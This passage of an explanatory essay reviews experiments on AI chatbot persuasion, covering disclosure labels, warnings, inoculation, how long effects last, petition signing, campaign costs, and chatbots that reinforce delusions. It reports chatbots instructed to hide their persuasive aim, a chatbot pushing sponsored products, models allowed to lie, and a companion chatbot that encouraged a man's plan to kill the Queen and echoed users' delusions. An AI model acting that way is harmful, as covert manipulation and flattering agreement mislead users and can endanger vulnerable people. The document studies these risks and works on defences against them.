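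Karabelnicoff and Madsen also found that a Bayesian model's predictions accounted for about 86 per cent of the variation in people's answers, with or without the label. This supports the idea that people combine source and argument sensibly. It doesn't show that they were right to discount the labelled emails, because lowering every answer by 7 points would leave that percentage unchanged. People also learn little about whether the sender's advice is good from knowing that ChatGPT edited the email.

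Other experiments have also produced conflicting results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which arguments persuaded people less when labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human, and another in which disclosing the use of AI made little difference to how persuasive people found messages tailored to their personality.

### When a label makes no difference

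If a label doesn't change a message's effect, people may have ignored the source, as the credulity account implies, or they may have judged the argument on its merits. A chatbot's explanation of why new roads fill up with traffic is as good or bad as the same explanation from an engineer. People who think an expert AI and a human expert are equally reliable should also respond to both the same way.

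Whether an AI made something matters more for a photograph than for an argument, because a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. People therefore sometimes use this information, which makes it less likely that they ignored the labels on policy messages, though they may pay more attention to a label on a picture than to one on an argument.

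The email study helps separate the two explanations, because it varied the quality of the argument as well as the label. Weak arguments had less effect whether or not the professionals saw the label, which suggests that they were judging the content.

People in a live conversation may also learn nothing new from a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one on 1,500 British adults in July 2026, the week before a European Union rule began requiring chatbot providers to ensure users know they are talking to an AI. Their chatbot shifted attitudes to a policy by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one. But in every group, 98 or 99 per cent of people knew they had talked to a chatbot, and almost 30 per cent of those shown no label remembered seeing one.

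### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested a fuller disclosure, which draws on the persuasion knowledge model that Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. In this model, people learn from experience what persuaders want and how they try to get it. When people recognise an attempt to persuade them, they use this knowledge to interpret it and decide how to respond. For example, a shopper who learns that a shop assistant earns commission will interpret a compliment about a coat differently. A disclosure should therefore have the most effect when it reveals an aim that people had not noticed.

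This resembles motivational vigilance. But someone who recognises a sales pitch may also resist simply because they dislike being pushed, and may then reject good arguments along with bad ones.

The fuller disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend, its method and an order to hide its goal. It cut the shift in attitudes to 6.3 points. People who saw it were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, and reported more counterarguments, by 0.5 points. They were not clearly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group without a disclosure, so they had not simply left the conversation early.

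These people used information about the source, which is hard to reconcile with simple credulity. They were still somewhat persuaded, which also makes sense, because a biased speaker can offer good reasons. But the experiment doesn't show whether people discounted weak reasons more than strong ones, and it can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its purpose may cause more suspicion than learning the purpose itself.

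Disclosing a commercial motive seems to do less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2 per cent of shoppers chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted one, compared with 22.4 per cent in an ordinary search and 26.8 per cent when the chatbot only listed the sponsored products first. Another group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them, but the researchers concluded that such disclosures appear insufficient. Investors in the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues followed the chatbot just as readily when they knew about the bank's bonus.

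Shoppers may already expect a shop to promote its own products, and the persuasion knowledge model predicts that a disclosure would then add little. They may also see no harm in a sponsored product if the alternatives are about as good. In both studies, though, people learned only that someone stood to gain, not what the chatbot had been instructed to do.

### General warnings

A warning can describe language models in general rather than a particular chatbot. For the preprint *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they can be instructed to persuade and to select information that favours one side. The two experiments involved 3,208 Americans. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy. In the second, xAI's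 Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions. The models argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 per cent, with a margin of error from 37 to 60 per cent. When they averaged the effect in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift without a warning. The estimate of about half therefore depends partly on how one combines two rather different experiments.

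In the second experiment, some people also learned that this particular chatbot had instructions to persuade them, and in which direction. This specific warning reduced the shift by 3.5 points and the general one by 3.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In theory the specific warning should have protected people more, since someone who knows that a chatbot would make the same claim whatever the facts has no reason to believe it without evidence. The chatbot's aim may have become obvious during the conversation anyway, or people may have responded more to being put on their guard than to what the warning said.

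General trust in AI did not fall detectably, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. This is weak evidence of selectivity, because people can think well of AI in general and still reject everything one chatbot tells them about housing. Both experiments concerned political opinions, so they could not measure whether people got better at telling true claims from false ones.

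### Warnings against accurate information

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings on conversations meant to correct mistaken beliefs. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held one of six views that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, tried to change their minds and was instructed to be truthful.

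Among participants who received no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Other participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party. After that warning, agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28 per cent less than without a warning. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 22 per cent gave it up completely after the warning, compared with 34 per cent without one.

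Republicans read a warning that ChatGPT leaned left, and Democrats read one that it leaned right. Both warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive, although everyone talked to the same model. Each group adjusted for the bias it had read about, whether or not that bias affected what ChatGPT said about rent control. Their vigilance was miscalibrated, because it made them less receptive to a correction that most economists would support.

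The transcripts also show that people wrote more and argued more after the strongest warning, so simple inattention does not explain the weaker correction. They used at least some of that extra effort to defend a view that economists think is wrong. An even-handed warning, which said that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to prevent it, weakened the correction less than the partisan warnings did. A designer who wants people to be careful therefore has a reason to avoid hinting that a chatbot is on the other political side.

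### Inoculation and training

A warning alerts people that they may face an attempt to persuade them, and inoculation also gives them practice in resisting it. William McGuire developed the idea of inoculation in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) explains that people meet a weakened form of a misleading argument and develop defences against stronger ones. In one trial, about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos that showed manipulation techniques such as emotional language, false choices and scapegoating.

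*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 inoculation experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. It also cites five other studies, with 7,286 people, in which training helped people recognise emotional manipulation but helped them tell true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. True stories can be emotional too, so people who recognise the technique may still misjudge the claim.

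Most of this evidence comes from posts, headlines and videos, so it is unclear whether the training works in a conversation. I doubt the usual lessons would transfer well. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, so someone trained to notice scapegoating and emotional language might find nothing suspicious. A lesson about chatbots could show people a one-sided case made entirely of true facts, then show them the facts it left out.

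What people learn will also depend on what they already think an AI is. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts from an earlier experiment on conspiracy beliefs. Some participants resisted the chatbot because they thought it was naive, and told it that it believed whatever anyone wrote down. A warning that models can repeat errors in their sources might make those people dismiss even more of what a chatbot says, but it could correct someone who thinks a chatbot consults all human knowledge. Wardle and colleagues recommend measuring people's beliefs about AI before the conversation, which few experiments have done.

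### Intellectual humility

Some people may be more selective without any training. Intellectual humility means recognising the limits of one's knowledge and being willing to revise one's beliefs. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, measured it in 99 students at a Polish university, using nine statements about health knowledge such as "My sources of health information may not be the best". Each student then read one of three dialogues written by GPT-4, in which an AI assistant gave advice about exercise and mental health.

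Students rated the credibility of three dialogues out of 7. The accurate one scored 5.3. A moderately false one, which made unsupported claims such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain", scored 3.7, and an absurd one, which invented electromagnetic fields in the muscles, scored 3.4. Students clearly distinguished the accurate dialogue from the other two, but not those two from each other.

Humbler students found the two false dialogues less credible (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but humility was almost unrelated to ratings of the accurate one (−0.04). Their doubt was selective, since general distrust should have lowered the ratings of all three. This result agrees with Danry and colleagues' finding that people who thought they knew a subject well were easier to mislead about it.

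The evidence is weak, however. Only 33 students read each dialogue, and the difference between the correlations for the accurate dialogue and the most false one could be due to chance. An analysis that combined the two false dialogues found clearer evidence of a difference, but Rządeczka and colleagues call it suggestive. Each condition used only one dialogue, so some other feature of the dialogues could also explain the result. On some of the humility questions, over 70 per cent of the students gave the highest possible answer, so the scale could barely distinguish between them.

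Even a reliable correlation between humility and recognising pseudoscience would not show that humility protects people. Learning more science may both help students recognise pseudoscience and show them how much they don't know. In that case, teaching people to agree that they could be wrong might have no effect on their judgment. It could even make them easier to persuade of something false, because openness to changing one's mind helps only if the new evidence is good. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to training in humility and test them on both accurate and false advice.

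### Choosing a measure and checking that it works

If people are credulous, warnings that leave all the checking to them will achieve little. Designers should then change the system instead, for example by preventing the model from inventing evidence, or by adding a pause before a decision so that people can question what they accepted. They could also tell the model to use only accurate claims, as Costello and colleagues did, though a selection of accurate facts can still mislead.

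If people's vigilance works and they lack only information, the designer should tell them who gave the chatbot its instructions and what those instructions are. Such disclosures are reliable only if whoever runs the chatbot is honest, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want them to be binding and open to audit. The disclosures may also have less effect once people have seen them many times.

If people's vigilance is miscalibrated, they need better cues to replace misleading ones. An educator could teach them that a chatbot can easily produce polished prose and long lists of facts, and a designer could show how often the model is right on similar questions. Feedback on whether the model's answers were correct is the most direct cue, where someone can provide it. Timing also matters, because people tend to disregard warnings that interrupt a task, according to research cited in *AI Watchdog*.

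In the experiments on disclosure and warnings, people responded to what they learned about a chatbot's aims, which fits miscalibrated vigilance better than credulity. Because people respond to this information, a vague or slanted warning can do harm. I would choose a specific, checkable disclosure over a general reminder to be suspicious, though nobody has yet shown that such disclosures make people more selective.

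To test that, an experimenter could randomly assign people to see the measure or not, and to talk with an AI that argues equally well for either a true claim or a false one. Suppose that without a warning, the AI raises belief in true claims by 12 points and in false claims by 8, a truth advantage of 4 points. A warning that cut these effects to 6 and 4 would look successful if the experimenter measured only false claims, but it would also halve the truth advantage to 2 points. A warning that cut them to 11 and 3 would double the advantage to 8 points.

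The experimenter should also ask people to accept or reject individual claims, to check that the measure raises d′ and not just the criterion. Another group should talk with an ordinary assistant that has not been told to persuade, because most chatbots people use after a lesson or a warning will be of that kind.

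## Whether laboratory persuasion lasts and carries over to ordinary life

Most experiments on persuasion by AI ask people to rate their opinion on a slider a few minutes after a conversation, and their answer has no consequences for them. Mercier holds that people are more careful with beliefs they will have to act on, so a woman who lowers her support for a bypass from 70 to 55 might still vote to build it. A shift that disappears within a week may have been little more than politeness. A shift that lasts or changes what people do is better evidence of how they treat what a chatbot tells them.

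### The 2024 conspiracy dialogues

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, reported a lasting effect. The method was much the same as in *Just the Facts*, their later study of which part of the conversation matters. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argued against each participant's own conspiracy theory, while a control group discussed something unrelated. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average, according to MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024). Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent, and about one participant in four stopped believing it. The effect had not shrunk two months later. Belief in other conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also fell.

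Only the first of the two experiments included follow-ups, at ten days and two months. The evidence for persistence therefore comes from at most 748 people, that experiment's sample size in the corrected data.

The correction followed a warning that the journal *Science* attached to the paper in 2026. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers said that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size, and *Science* began to evaluate them. The abstract accompanying the data that Costello and colleagues posted in September 2026 still reports a 20 per cent reduction lasting two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the results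 in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Data errors are therefore unlikely to explain the main effect.

In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton notes that most participants still believed their theory afterwards. He thinks the longings behind such beliefs remain, and compares conspiracy theories to junk food that leaves people hungry. The conversations also worked less well on people who said the theory was central to their worldview. Wardle and colleagues analysed the transcripts and found that the people most invested in a theory resisted most. One of them told the chatbot that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Plausibility checking would produce this pattern, because a claim that contradicts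 a central belief also contradicts many others.

How long a new belief lasts doesn't show how carefully the person examined it. Someone who believed an invented figure without checking it could still remember it two months later, particularly if nobody challenged it. If people became more critical of claims the chatbot had never discussed, that would be better evidence of vigilance. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two later experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some discussed their theory with a chatbot, and others read a sheet of 15 facts or talked about cats and dogs. The results suggest that one conversation could make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about future events. They may have learned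 to ask for evidence, or just to doubt anything that sounds like a conspiracy theory.

### How quickly political effects fade

Changes in political opinion have not lasted as well. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Support for such policies rose by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 remained after five weeks. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case raised support by 0.35 points, of which 0.20 remained.

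The table compares this result with other follow-ups, including one from a study of election candidates by Lin and others.

| Topic and study | Time until follow-up | Share of the first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues | 2 months | About all |
| British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Immigration, Chen and colleagues | 5 weeks | 57% |
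| Election candidates, Lin and colleagues | More than a month | About a third |
| British policy proposals, Hackenburg and colleagues | 5–10 months | 15% |

The share of the effect that lasts depends partly on how researchers measure it. When Chen and colleagues counted the people who agreed with the tuition policy, the effect fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so 38 per cent of it remained.

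The effect also seems to fade more slowly as time passes. If it lost 60 per cent of its size every month, only 1 per cent would be left after five months, not the 15 per cent in the last row. This comparison is rough because the rows come from different models and topics, but it suggests that a small part of the effect lasts much longer than the rest.

People might return towards their old opinion because they forget the chatbot's reasons, because they hear good counterarguments, or because they changed their rating only to be agreeable. The first two could happen to a vigilant person, so fading isn't evidence that the original change was thoughtless. Frequent counterarguments might also explain why persuasion fades faster on political issues than on conspiracy theories. Arguments about immigration are in the news every day, but someone who gives up a conspiracy theory about the moon landing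 may never hear a new argument for it. Researchers could test these explanations by asking people at the follow-up which of the chatbot's reasons they remember and what they have heard about the issue since.

### Voters and their candidates

Opinions about a presidential candidate matter more in practice than opinions about most policy proposals, and voters usually know more about the candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments on the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). Each participant talked with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the model would try to persuade them.

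Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris model moved almost 4 points towards her. Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump model moved just over 2 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about 10 points. People whose model supported the candidate they already preferred became more favourable too, but the models appeared to have a larger effect on opponents, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*

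The vigilance account would predict the small American effects if voters there had firm opinions and a lot of information. Canadians and Poles may have been less attached to their candidates, or they may have learned more from the models, but the countries differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right. The effect on opponents may be larger only because supporters had less room to move up.

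People can rate a candidate higher without changing their vote. A Trump supporter who moves from 5 to 9 on a scale of support for Harris will still vote for Trump. People switch sides more readily on policy questions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with debaters and canvassers, 48 per cent of those who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. Together with the American results, these findings fit Mercier's view that people hold some beliefs more loosely than others, but they can't confirm it because the experiments used different models and instructions.

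### Acting without a change of mind

If people guard their actions more closely than their opinions, their actions should be harder for an AI to influence. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, using 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign a petition by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive updates. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant completed every step.

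The AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a non-political conversation. In the first experiment, people also gave 8 pence more to the organisation behind the petition. The AI in the donation experiment also influenced what people did, raising more money than professional canvassers.

The people who acted had mostly not changed their minds, so these effects are less of a problem for Mercier than they appear. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, and it increased signing mainly among those who already did. A supporter of nuclear disarmament who signs when asked has made a small effort for an opinion she already had, rather than accepted a new claim without checking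 it.

Facts also mattered less for signing than for attitudes. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Signing rose by 21.2 points when the model helped people plan when and how they would act, and by 23.7 points when it could combine all the strategies.

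Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. This evidence is weak because they tested only eight strategies. By the usual approximation, their estimate of 0.18 is compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight strategies also raised signing by similar amounts, so there was little variation to explain. The experiments show that attitude effects are a poor basis for predicting behaviour, but participants were paid to take part, and signing is much easier than getting vaccinated or changing one's diet.

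### Getting people to talk to it

A person has to encounter a message before she can accept it, and laboratories take care of the first step by paying people to be there. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate what it would cost outside. They advertised a chatbot on the social media company Meta's platforms for $199.74, and 55 people wrote it at least one message. With computing costs, each conversation came to $3.68. If 5 in every 100 people who talked to it stayed persuaded, as in the tuition experiment five weeks later, each persuaded voter would cost:

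$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74

Offering people $1 to talk to the chatbot lowered the cost to $53, and using a paid survey website lowered it to $48. The researchers estimated the cost for ordinary video advertising at $100, which makes the chatbot look cheaper.

The cost comparison rests on assumptions that favour the chatbot, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge. In their second experiment, real campaign advertisements persuaded people about as well as a chatbot did. They then asked 12 experts how much of its measured effect an advertisement would keep outside a survey. The median answer was 14 per cent, but their cost calculation used the lowest answer, 1 per cent, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. With the median answer and the same price of 5 cents per viewing, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. To match that, a chatbot at $3.68 per conversation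 would have to persuade about half of the people who talked to it.

The chatbots in these experiments may have been less persuasive than they could have been. Their instructions emphasised listening and building rapport, and the chatbots wrote only about 260 to 280 words in a typical conversation. The AI that beat elite debaters wrote more than that in a single reply. But better arguments can't persuade people who never start a conversation, and few people did. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid offer, only 73 wrote two or more messages, and another 29 stopped after one.

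People who start talking to a chatbot may continue for a while. In the 2025 political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants needed only two turns to earn a fixed fee but averaged seven. However, they had already agreed to take part in a study, and Chen and colleagues noticed that people recruited through the survey website were more willing to engage with the chatbot than those recruited through Meta. People who accept an invitation to discuss politics with a machine may also be unusually open to persuasion or eager to argue.

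The following calculation combines the steps for a million adults before a referendum. In the first case, a campaign advertises a chatbot, and a rival campaign persuades half as many people of the opposite view. The response rate and the lasting effect come from Chen and colleagues. In the second case, a company's everyday assistant leans slightly to one side. The figures for this case are assumptions: 30 per cent of people ask the assistant about the referendum, its lasting effect is one fifth as large as in the first case, and no rival leans the other way.

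| Step | Advertised chatbot | Everyday assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Discuss the referendum with it | 8,800 | 300,000 |
| Still persuaded after five weeks | 440 | 3,000 |
| Persuaded the other way by a rival | 220 | 0 |
| Net change in supporters | 220 | 3,000 |

The assistant has the larger effect, although it is much less persuasive, because people are already using it. If only 2 per cent of them asked it about the referendum, the net change would be 200 people, about the same as for the campaign. Even 3,000 people are only 0.3 per cent of the adults, enough to decide only a very close vote. This estimate therefore depends more on how people use chatbots in ordinary life than on how much a conversation changes a participant's rating in an experiment.

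### Stafford's case for optimism

In December 2025, soon after the candidate experiments appeared, Tom Stafford argued in *Language models are persuasive* that the results were good news. The models had persuaded people with evidence and argument, while psychological techniques and personal tailoring had added little. Stafford concludes that language models have no special words that make people believe them and change minds the way people do, by talking, although a conversation can now take place without a human on the other side.

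Stafford also expects three things to limit the effects. Someone persuaded by one model is likely to hear the opposite case too, especially during an election. The circumstances that shaped people's opinions will still be there after the conversation. If models start spreading lies, people will trust them less, and the models will lose their power to persuade. Stafford compares models to books, which people have been able to fill with lies for thousands of years without making truth worthless.

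The quick fading of political effects supports part of Stafford's argument, but experiments give less support to the claim about truth. Responding to reasons protects people only if they can tell good reasons from bad ones, and a model that was allowed to lie moved people about as far towards conspiracy theories as away from them. Stafford's optimism depends more on what happens afterwards, when fact-checkers, journalists and friends have had time to object.

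The prediction about trust also depends on people finding out that a model is unreliable, and many everyday decisions never give them that feedback. When DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, their general trust in AI chatbots fell by 0.10 standard deviations, and their willingness to let an AI challenge their opinions again fell by 0.20. People can therefore withdraw trust, as Stafford expects, but here they did so because of a warning rather than an error they had caught.

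A chatbot's errors are also harder to expose than a book's. Everyone who buys a book gets the same text, so one reviewer can point out a false statement to all its readers. A chatbot's answers are private and vary from one conversation to the next. A journalist may find a false answer without learning who else received it, and the people who did may never see the correction.

### Daily use and a shared adviser

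Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, worry more about scale, speed and coordination than about the power of any one message. They describe accounts linked to an operation based in China that used AI to write polarising posts on both sides of politics. With many such accounts, an operator can make an opinion look widely shared. A reader who checks what other people think will count one source many times if she treats each account as independent.

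The same mistake can happen with a single chatbot. Suppose its opinion is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. A person who is 50 per cent confident should rise to about 55 per cent after hearing it. If she asks again on nine other days and treats each similar answer as new evidence, the combined ratio is 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6.2, and her confidence rises to 86 per cent. Each answer moves her only a little, so an experiment with one conversation would hardly detect the problem.

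Checking an AI system's claim with a friend may not help if the friend uses the same system. People who consult different advisers can discover some of the advisers' mistakes by comparing what they were told, because the mistakes differ. If everyone consults one model, they all receive the same mistakes, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Rival messages cancel out only if people hear them from sources that really differ.

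Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form parasocial relationships with them, which are one-sided attachments like those a viewer may feel to a television presenter. They add that long-term use would be expensive, which is true for a campaign that has to pay for every conversation, but not for a company whose customers come back on their own.

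There is little direct evidence about this kind of dependence. Someone who asks a chatbot about everything may stop checking its answers and lose the knowledge she would need to check them. But regular use also gives her more chances to catch errors on subjects she knows. Quiz takers became slightly less willing to follow Claude to wrong answers as they answered more questions. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use a chatbot less, follow everyone for months, and periodically test whether they can still reject its false answers.

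### Chatbots and delusions

In a few cases, long use of a chatbot has accompanied a serious break with reality. On Christmas Day 2021, a man entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He was psychotic and had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot whose replies encouraged his plan. An English court sentenced him in 2023.

The Romanian news report *Chatboții cu inteligență artificială pot influența modul în care oamenii văd realitatea* describes research on how a chatbot can reinforce a false belief. The chatbot often builds its answers around the user's own interpretation of events. Because the user sees it as both a source of information and a companion who seems to understand, he may take its agreement as independent confirmation when it is largely repeating his own idea. A friend might contradict him or refuse to go on, but a companion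 chatbot is available at any hour and can keep confirming stories of persecution or revenge. The researchers think lonely or isolated people are more vulnerable, and such people also have fewer others around them to object.

Cases in which a chatbot reinforces a user's delusion are poor evidence that people in general are credulous. In the persuasion experiments, chatbots usually argued against what people thought, whereas in these cases the belief often comes from the user, and the chatbot agrees and elaborates. A credulous person would also accept a correction from a doctor or a sister, but people with delusions typically trust whoever supports the belief and hold on to it when anyone disagrees. Illness can also change how people weigh evidence, so their reactions are an unreliable guide to how healthy people would react.

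A count of cases also can't show how often chatbots cause delusions. If 1 in 10,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users would develop a delusion in a given year even if the chatbot had no effect, there would be 10,000 such cases, and many of those users would probably have talked to it about their beliefs. Researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, and find out whether the delusion or the heavy use came first. A chatbot that made delusions only slightly more common could harm many people, even if nearly everyone else judged its answers sensibly.
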